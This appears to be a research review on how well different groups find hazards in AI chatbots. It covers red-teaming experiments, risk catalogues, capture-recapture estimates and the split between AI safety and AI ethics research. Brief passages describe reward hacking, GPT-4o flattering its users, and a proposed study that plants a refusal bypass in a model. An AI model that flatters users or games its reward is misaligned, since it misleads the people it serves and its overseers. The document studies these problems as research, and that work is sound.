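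When the instructions named a group, half of the attacks came from members of that group and half from outsiders. Two other people then read each conversation and rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule. These raters usually belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers sent some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both raters' explanations before giving a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings because a majority vote can hide the view of the people a remark is about. Some disagreements were about the rule itself, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it.

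| Outcome | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester made the chatbot break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Tester made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Rater judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Rater judged that the chatbot broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | about 0.35 |

Belonging to the group changed how people judged hate speech, but it made no detectable difference to whether they could provoke a fault. For the two rules combined, members saw a violation in 45 percent of conversations and outsiders in 38 or 39 percent. (The paper's running text gives 30 percent for outsiders, which doesn't match its tables.)

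Members objected more often to indirect allusions and to "positive" stereotypes, but outsiders seemed to object more often when the chatbot left a user's offensive remark unchallenged, so outsiders were not simply less sensitive. A developer that used raters from only one group would undercount the faults that the other group notices more often. But hate speech and stereotypes were already listed as hazards before the experiment began, so it tested recognition of known hazards and offers little evidence on who would think of new ones.

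Weidinger and colleagues also sorted their conversations by theme, along with those from two earlier red-teaming exercises and a set of real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. About 30 percent of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3 percent of STAR's and about half a percent or less of those from each earlier exercise. Differences in writing style may have affected the sorting, and users also flag things that are merely annoying. Still, three sets of testers, working under quite different instructions, produced very few conversations in the area where users complained most.

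### The effect of the instructions

STAR's program determined much of what its testers looked for, so instructions can matter as well as people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested this by using the same language model as the tester throughout and changing only its instructions. They wrote 45 versions and used them for 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm produced more successful attacks than instructions of intermediate specificity. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm.

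The attacker was a machine, and a successful attack isn't the same as a new hazard. But the result suggests a problem for studies comparing engineers with psychologists. If each group writes its own instructions, the comparison can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the wording. Bengio and colleagues list both the makeup of a red team and its instructions among the factors that can change which risks it covers. A psychologist might therefore have more influence by spending an afternoon on the instructions for 200 testers than by joining them as one more tester.

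### Lists from developers, researchers and the public

Researchers can also compare lists of risks that different groups have already made. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers on Hugging Face describe their models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates. The study compared the risks described in the cards with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 recorded incidents. The table gives each subject's share of the total.

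| Subject | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, and hardly ever about overreliance, the category closest to emotional dependence. This doesn't show that developers can't see social hazards, because a model card describes one model, while researchers were writing about the whole technology. The developer of a program that sorts bird photographs, for example, has no reason to mention emotional dependence. A low percentage also doesn't mean that developers missed a hazard, since the percentages measure how much attention it received and a single mention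 is enough to put it on a list.

Members of the public think of social hazards without much prompting. When *Particip-AI* (2024) asked people how future uses of AI might cause harm through misuse or unintended consequences, social and psychological effects were the most common theme, at 35.3 percent. Manipulation alone accounted for 12.9 percent. Only two of the twelve companies in METR's comparison included manipulation in their safety frameworks. The companies had surely heard of it, though, so their lists probably reflect decisions about what to include more than a failure to think of it.

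Users can also report harms that experts have not named. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and build a list of those harms without starting from an existing taxonomy. The users' list fully covered 13 of the 24 entries in an expert list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly covered eight and missed three. It also contained harms that the expert list lacked, including grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and unfair treatment of gig workers by the software that sets their pay.

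The missing entries were abstract, such as the concentration of power. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few for the method to give them a category, so the method can drop a rare hazard even after somebody has reported it. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. People grieve for an AI companion only after the company has discontinued it, so such a list is much more useful for the next release than for the current one.

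Lay people also miss some hazards. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, after eight experts had agreed on what had gone wrong in each. Participants were widely aware of faults they could see in an answer, such as invented facts, but often unaware of faults that arose earlier, such as a developer's careless collection of data. Replacing engineers with users would therefore reveal some new hazards but miss some that engineers would find.

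Experts and lay people also differ on how serious they think the same risks are. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. The average risk rating was 19.3 percent among the experts and 34.7 percent among the public. A company that asks only AI experts which hazards are serious enough to test for will probably get a shorter list than if it also asked the public, though these ratings don't show which group was right.

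### What child safety practitioners noticed

Professional training bears more directly on the question than demographic group does. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work with vulnerable young people. Many of the interviewees were social workers, therapists, counselors or psychologists. Each judged chatbots' replies to two or three messages that researchers had written in the voice of a child in trouble.

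In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. Participants were alarmed by a reply that helped with the gift and ignored the relationship. A filter for prohibited content would not flag a list of gifts. Participants also criticized refusals, which safety benchmarks commonly count as safe, because a child who finally asks for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless. One participant pointed out that a child who doesn't realize that a relationship is abusive won't call a number labeled "national sexual assault".

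An engineer could probably spot the age gap, but the remark about the hotline seems much more likely to come from someone who has watched children decide whether to call one. However, the study had no engineers for comparison. The researchers also chose the scenarios, so the practitioners judged replies rather than searching for hazards. The practitioners also disagreed among themselves, for instance about how specific a chatbot's advice should be.

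### Older evidence from software and hospitals

The most direct evidence on disciplinary training predates today's chatbots. It comes from *requirements inspections*, in which people read a description of what a program should do and look for defects. *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections* (Carver, Nagappan and Page, 2008) reports a controlled experiment with more than 70 professionals at Microsoft. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer scientists. A higher degree made no significant difference, but experience in writing requirements helped.

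Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 developers at three companies in Turkey. Again, people with degrees in fields related to software engineering did worse. One possible reason is that software engineers fill in the gaps in a vague requirement from habit, while people from other fields notice them.

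This is better support for mixed teams than most of the research on AI, but researchers can't assign degrees at random. If a software company hires a historian only when she is exceptional, its historians will do well for reasons unrelated to history. The replication doesn't solve this problem, because the Turkish companies may have hired in the same way. The participants also all worked in software, whatever they had studied, so they were hardly outsiders.

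A requirements document is also easier to search than a chatbot, because it is finite and colleagues can usually agree that something is a defect once somebody points it out. Dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to appear, and people may still disagree about whether it is harmful. I would apply to chatbots the general finding that training in the field can be a handicap when looking for faults, but not the size of the effect.

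Hospitals use *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which staff list the ways each step of a process could go wrong. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes its use at a British radiotherapy center, where a facilitator listed 34 possible failures. A multidisciplinary meeting then removed two and added four, which made up 11 percent of the final 36. Participants might have added more if they had started without a list. Before the meeting, individual scores for half of the original 34 had differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale for severity, frequency or ease of detection. As in STAR, people seem to have differed more in judging problems than in finding them.

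### Language models as extra members of the team

A developer without a psychologist can ask a language model to list what a psychologist might worry about. *Farsight* is a tool for people designing AI applications that suggests harms an application could cause. To evaluate it, *Farsight* (2024) collected harms that participants had thought of themselves and harms that they had taken from the tool and then edited. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid the participant had used. People still decided what went on the list, so the study can't show whether a model could replace them.

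Models can also draw on hazards that journalists have already described. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) covers impacts such as chatbots that inspire false feelings of love in vulnerable people. But some of the models in that study were unreliable. About 15 percent of the statements that one model generated were not negative impacts.

The choice of model can greatly affect how thorough an analysis is. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) had models from five vendors carry out STPA, a method for examining how each of a system's control actions could be unsafe. Their thoroughness varied more than threefold. The tool also analyzed itself and identified 15 hazards, linking each to an unsafe action. The software is built to make those links, so they don't show whether it missed any hazards.

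Using several models to list hazards may add less than it seems to. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models' ratings of harmful answers agreed with each other but not with the ratings of students or experts. If models also tend to list the same hazards, a developer who uses five of them might take their agreement as a sign that nothing is missing.

### Estimating what both teams missed

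Agreement between two teams' lists of hazards can be useful evidence if the teams are independent. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

Suppose team A lists 40 hazards, team B lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all hazards, the estimated total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together the teams found 58 (40 + 30 − 12), so they missed about 42.

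If the lists share 24 hazards, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams found 46 of them, which leaves only four to find. The developer would feel much safer, even though its combined list is shorter.

That confidence can be mistaken if both teams have the same training. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 50 technical and 50 social, and both teams consist of engineers who never think of the social ones. Team A finds 80 percent of the technical hazards, which is 40, and team B finds 60 percent, which is 30. By chance, team A has also found 80 percent of team B's 30, so the teams share 24. The formula then estimates 50 hazards in total. The combined list of 46 looks 92 percent complete, but it contains less than half of the 100 hazards.

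The estimate can also be too high. If team A consists of engineers who find 40 technical hazards and team B of psychologists who find 30 social ones, they have found 70 of the 100 hazards but none in common, so the formula divides by zero. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each number before dividing and then subtracts one from the result, which gives 41 × 31 / 1 − 1 = 1,270 hazards. A developer could avoid most of this error by using at least two teams from each discipline and estimating technical and social hazards separately.

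*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that software engineers have used capture-recapture for inspections since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a catch. Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 review sessions but could not yet check their estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

The simple formula allows one team to be better than the other, but it assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that relax this assumption. These versions still can't account for a kind of hazard that nobody on any team would think of. Two lists are also very few, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

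Someone must also decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. In wildlife studies, an error in genetic identification can cause one animal to be counted as two, which inflates the estimated population. Similarly, if one team writes "emotional dependence" and the other writes "users can't stop talking to it", a careless reader may count two hazards. Missing four such matches in the first example would reduce the overlap from 12 to 8 and raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

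*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method also requires a record of what each team found alone and what both found. A workshop that writes everything on one whiteboard loses this information. The project described in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) kept it by having three groups, covering ethics and law, healthcare, and technology, examine a diabetes prediction tool independently before reading each other's reports. Developers of frontier models could do the same with little extra effort, provided they kept the first drafts.

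### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given engineering teams and mixed teams the same frontier model and compared the hazards they found. Some studies come close. *AI LEGO* (2025) randomly assigned 18 practitioners to six teams, but every team had one developer, one product manager and one designer, so it couldn't show the effect of a different mix. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) reports practitioners' accounts of how diverse teams help to identify bias. These accounts may overstate the benefit, because people who value diverse teams may mainly remember the occasions when they helped.

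A developer could run the experiment by training a copy of a model to have deliberate faults. Some would be technical, such as a way around its refusal to write malicious code, and some social, such as flattery that grows over a long conversation. Half of the teams looking for the faults would consist of engineers, and half would include psychologists or sociologists. The developer would give every team the same instructions, access and time, and would balance race, gender and age between the two groups so that these could not explain a difference in results.

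The experiment would be feasible. Suppose mixed teams find five more hazards on average, and the standard deviation among teams of the same kind is eight. About 41 teams of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With four people per team, the experiment would need 328 people, slightly more than the 313 who took part in STAR.

Planted faults are easy to score, but they include only what the researchers thought of. The teams would also find real hazards, which are harder to judge. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two hospital teams' work against direct observation, the opinions of other professionals and the hospital's incident reports. The same checks would work for a chatbot, although incident reports would be available only after release.

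Another useful group would be engineers who get a short guide written by social scientists. If they did as well as the mixed teams, a company could get most of the benefit from a document. If they did worse, it would perhaps be because a guide contains only the hazards its writers thought of, while a colleague in the room can react to what the model has just done. Experts can miss things either way. Google DeepMind consulted experts in four social sciences about which manipulative cues to count, and its list still omits flattery.

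## The divide between AI ethics and AI safety research

Mixed teams are harder to assemble because the researchers who study AI's harms have split into two communities. *AI safety* research focuses on misuse, misalignment and catastrophic risk from very capable systems, while *AI ethics* research focuses on harms to people and groups from systems already in use. The developers' frameworks grew out of AI safety, so if the two communities rarely exchange ideas, the frameworks may omit hazards that ethics researchers have described in detail.

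### Where the two communities come from

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and wipe out humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into problems engineers could work on, such as *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It developed largely outside universities and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority.

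AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and social research on technology. Silva and Oduro (2026) write in *Whose Safety?* that the field grew out of studies of deployed systems, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both began in 2018.

The two communities can see different problems in the same failure. Suppose a program trained on a company's past hiring decisions rejects most women. A safety researcher would typically blame the training objective, which rewarded the program for copying old decisions. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why those decisions favored men, and whether the company should automate hiring at all.

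### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found the papers with two lists of keywords and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. They then scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by the scores of their papers.

*Homophily* is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of coauthor links that join two people on the same side, which was 83.1 percent. It would be about 50 percent if the sides were equally large and people chose coauthors without regard to side.

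Roytburg and Miller checked this figure with a *shuffled-label test*. They kept every coauthor link in place, randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times, and recalculated the figure each time. The real homophily was significantly higher than in the shuffled versions, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The way authors are labeled is a bigger problem. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as links between people who work exclusively on one side. But an author counts as purely safety only if all their papers do, and the same goes for ethics, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never share a paper in this collection. Every link across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Such people made up 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers, and the calculation apparently assigned them to the side they leaned toward.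 Since half of these regular authors use both vocabularies, the community is less divided than the 83.1 percent suggests.

Coauthors also tend to get the same label because they share a paper. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper accounts for about half of each person's score. Shuffling the labels breaks this connection, so some of the gap between the real and shuffled figures comes from the method. A fairer comparison would label each author using only the papers that the other did not write.

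The paper's other well-known result is that about 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two sides, although the figures in its results table are for authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of coauthors between safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whichever side they are on, so we can learn little about the divide from this result.

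The evidence from distances between the two sides is similarly mixed. Five or fewer links connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected this closely, so on average an ethics researcher was slightly less likely to be within five links of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher.

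### What the papers contain

To see what each side studies, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
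|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyze a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Design attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro focus mainly on harm to Black people, and argue that the field's idea of humanity leaves them out. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities, even though some safeguards cause racial harm. Several papers found that methods for reducing toxic language work against speakers of African American English, for example by flagging harmless sentences, but those papers presented the problem as one of ethics.

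The safety papers also focused surprisingly little on catastrophe. Only 28, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by models or ways to control models. Most of the rest dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave well.

### How much depends on the definitions

The size of the safety field depends heavily on how researchers define it. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, and their own method classified only 27.3 percent of them that way. It classified most of the others as general machine learning or as work on reliability, such as making image classifiers work on blurred photographs. The two studies agreed much more often on ethics, at 81.1 percent. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, safety and ethics had almost equal numbers of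 papers across the whole period.

The contrast between 11 and 78 percent depends partly on how harm was defined. Abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general did not count as mentioning harm to people. Silva and Oduro also classed social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this choice partly determines the result, so they separately checked which words each abstract used for racial harm. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 used safety vocabulary.

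The difference in human studies is harder to dismiss, because researchers who have run an experiment on people usually mention it in the abstract. But the count leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where much of the best work on human influence appeared. AISI published its main persuasion experiments in *Science*, and Google DeepMind released its manipulation studies as company research. The 1.1 percent amounts to about 24 papers. Adding a hundred missing studies would raise it to about 5 percent, still half the figure for ethics.

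### Problems the two fields share

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzed 3,555 papers. About half came from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and the rest were safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined ideas from both.

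By this measure, 95.4 percent of the papers were "disengaged". The word can wrongly suggest a refusal to talk, since hiring discrimination may be irrelevant to a paper on how to make a robot explore safely. The scores are also fairly uncertain. The researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 and 0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores.

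Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Of those 32, 26 were ethics papers, some of which argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

The two fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, how to stop misuse and how to teach a model human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found emotional over-reliance on AI among the risks in the ethics papers and sycophancy among those in the safety papers. A chatbot that flatters people until they depend on it poses both risks, so a team that read only one literature could miss one of them.

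Some researchers propose that the two communities work together on shared problems without trying to merge or adopt the same values. They suggest agreeing on what an evaluation can prove, since researchers on both sides already doubt many benchmarks. They also suggest studying how safeguards interfere with each other, as when a toxicity filter silences the people it should protect. Other proposed areas for joint work are openly available models, harms that arise when many AI systems interact, and public oversight of competition between developers.

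This seems a sensible way to start, but the 59 papers that connect the two fields are mostly about values and governance. None of them dealt with robustness to attack, a subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Engineers who build defenses against attacks would find little in the connecting papers that applies directly to their work.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of AI safety often make the *distraction argument*, which holds that because money, talent and attention are limited, concern about a speculative catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some prominent figures have invited this criticism. Silva and Oduro cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that bias and discrimination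 were a less serious threat to humanity than machines replacing us as the "apex intelligence".

Ranking one danger above another doesn't have to mean neglecting the second. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. One step is that such talk creates hype and investment. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the rapid development then made more people worry. Even if the talk did create hype, it would not necessarily take anything away from work on present harms. They do accept that technology executives who lobby against regulation could distract from those harms.

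Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group considered these immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe.

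The second experiment did provide weak evidence of distraction. People who had read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction.

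This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it for the broader claim that such worries usually add to each other. But a reader can worry about a second danger without neglecting the first, while a company with ten testers has to choose what each of them works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

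The evidence about institutions is thin and mixed. According to the abstract of Lazar and Nelson's 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, as reproduced on the Social Science Research Council's website, major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The distraction argument predicts this pattern, but companies also cut teams to save money. In published research, Silva and Oduro found that ethics rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent of all papers while safety research grew rapidly, so the growth in safety did not shrink ethics research overall. The share of ethics papers did fall at the general machine learning and language conferences, and nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown without the growth in safety research.

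Another reply is that safety research already deals with present harms. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found a great deal of work on the faults of current systems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and other common subjects were poor monitoring and unsafe exploration by learning systems. The field therefore studies more than extinction, but these are engineering faults, and a chatbot without them could still isolate its users. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the research on chatbots and their users was published.

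In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Under this definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy would belong to the field. That would make it harder to exclude these subjects from a safety team's duties, but the team would still need time to work on them.

Present and catastrophic harms may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's systems could make other existential risks worse. Misinformation, for example, might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. Expert ratings also mix the two kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, and the five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years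 included false information as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

### Whether engineers can use ethics research

Roytburg and Miller use the term *scoping argument* for safety researchers' main complaint about ethics research, which is that it criticizes whole social systems and leaves engineers with little they can act on. For example, an engineer asked to make a hiring program just would not know which line of code to change.

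Much ethics research is more specific than this. More than two thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's collection used automated metrics, and 883 papers dealt with the fair distribution of things like jobs and loans. A researcher can turn "justice" into a requirement that a hiring program recommend qualified men and women at the same rate, and an engineer can test for that. Model cards also first appeared in ethics research.

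The complaint is stronger for harms that depend on a whole institution, where the remedy may be a law or a decision not to sell the product. But a team identifies hazards before anyone chooses a remedy. It can list dependence on a chatbot as a hazard without deciding whether the answer is new training data, a time limit or a different business model. If engineers drop every hazard they cannot fix in the model, they will tend to drop those that come from how people use it.

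The complaint that "justice" is hard to program could apply equally to "loss of control". Safety researchers dealt with this difficulty by inventing tests for narrower problems. Ethics researchers who want a developer to add a hazard to its list could do the same, though a narrow test can leave out what made the problem serious.

### How the divide affects hazard lists

The divide can affect a list of hazards most obviously through vocabulary. Silva and Oduro found that safety abstracts mostly describe what a model does, with words like "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", while ethics abstracts describe who is affected, with words like "groups" and "social". A tester who thinks in terms of attacks will look for an attacker, but there was no attacker when GPT-4o flattered its users. Some hazards fit neither vocabulary well. The keywords that Roytburg and Miller print include "strategic manipulation"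 for safety and "human autonomy" for ethics, but neither list contains sycophancy or emotional dependence.

Broadening the word "safety" may not resolve this divide. In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris used it to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". His concern also applies to developers, because a company can adopt the wider definition publicly without changing its tests.

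The two fields are also used to different kinds of evidence. A team that mostly reads papers with benchmark scores may distrust an interview study, and OpenAI's framework goes further by tracking only hazards the company can measure. Recruiting ethics researchers would only partly correct this, because about nine in ten ethics papers do not study people either. Teams that drew on psychology and political science ran most of the experiments on persuasion and dependence, and someone trained in philosophy or law may be no better prepared to run one than an engineer.

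Personal networks can influence who reviews a list of hazards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarizing the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, describes a safety community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. If a developer asked its safety researchers to suggest past coauthors as reviewers, about a quarter of the names would come from the ethics side, going by Roytburg and Miller's figures. The developer might still get nobody who has studied dependence.

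Organizers can get around these networks by deliberately inviting people from both communities. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day workshop at Stanford in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. A developer could invite both groups to review a draft hazard list, but it would also need to invite behavioral scientists, who may belong to neither.

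## The claim that social scientists are marginalized in AI labs

A behavioral scientist who reviews one draft list has far less influence than one who works at the company and can delay a launch. Since 2019, people inside and outside the labs have argued that social science has too small a role in AI safety work. They have meant quite different things, and some versions of the complaint have much better evidence than others.

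### How the complaint changed

The best-known appeal, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), came from Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, two researchers at OpenAI. It discussed plans to train AI on people's judgments about which answers are better. People are biased, often lack expertise, and may answer differently when a question is reworded, so a system could learn their mistakes along with their values.

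One proposed remedy was *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, one system recommends a holiday in Bali, and the other objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still weigh these arguments. But Irving and Askell expected debate to work only with fairly good judges, because a weak judge would reward arguments that exploit the judge's biases.

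How well people judge is a question for psychologists. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which humans would play the AI debaters, so the researchers would need no background in machine learning. In its announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full-time.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" offered social scientists a narrower job than finding hazards. Irving and Askell already knew what could go wrong and wanted them to measure how people would behave. Human behavior was still a good subject to choose, since training on users' approval later helped make GPT-4o flatter them.

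Sloane and Moss objected to this kind of invitation later in 2019, in the comment *AI's social sciences deficit*. They thought technologists were welcoming only quantitative social science, although AI fails people in real life rather than in a laboratory. Lazar and Nelson went further in a 2023 *Science* article, calling the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and arguing that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's dangers, according to the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website.

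Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, come closest to a claim about hazard identification. They think AI researchers are well placed to change how a model works, but social scientists are better at anticipating its effects on society. For example, an engineer can check that a photo filter makes faces thinner as intended, while a social psychologist would ask what the filter does to teenagers who dislike their bodies. Their argument relies on past cases of harm, and they do not compare what the two professions find.

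By 2026 some critics had nearly the opposite worry. In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) summarizes a New York Times essay he wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. They argue that the US government has cut funding for social science while AI companies build their own social science programs and hire academics to staff them. They fear the companies are more interested in smoothing the transition to AI than in questioning it.

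The claim that social scientists are "marginalized" can mean four things, which are easier to test separately: that labs employ few of them, that they must first pass as engineers to be hired, that labs welcome experiments but not fieldwork or interviews, and that their findings cannot stop a release.

### How many social scientists the labs employ

No public census of the disciplines in frontier safety teams appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether social scientists are few. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. To take an invented share, if one in ten of 300 passengers were a social scientist, the whole industry would have 30. The real share could be much lower or higher.

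Two researchers could count different numbers of social scientists from the same staff list. Someone going by job titles would probably count Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics until July 2026, as a philosopher, but her doctorate is in political science, according to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026). Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is the opposite case, since it studies society but its founder trained in computational neuroscience.

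Job openings are easier to observe. A computational cognitive scientist wrote *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* some time after Irving and Askell's appeal. The post estimates that only zero to two jobs a year matched the work Irving and Askell had described. This is one person's impression of a narrow kind of job, but the writer had the right training and had spent several years looking for such jobs.

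Demand has clearly grown, at least for some disciplines. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July 2026. OpenAI's chief economist is on leave from Duke University. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reports that more labs are recruiting philosophers, though philosophers usually have no more training in experiments on people than engineers do.

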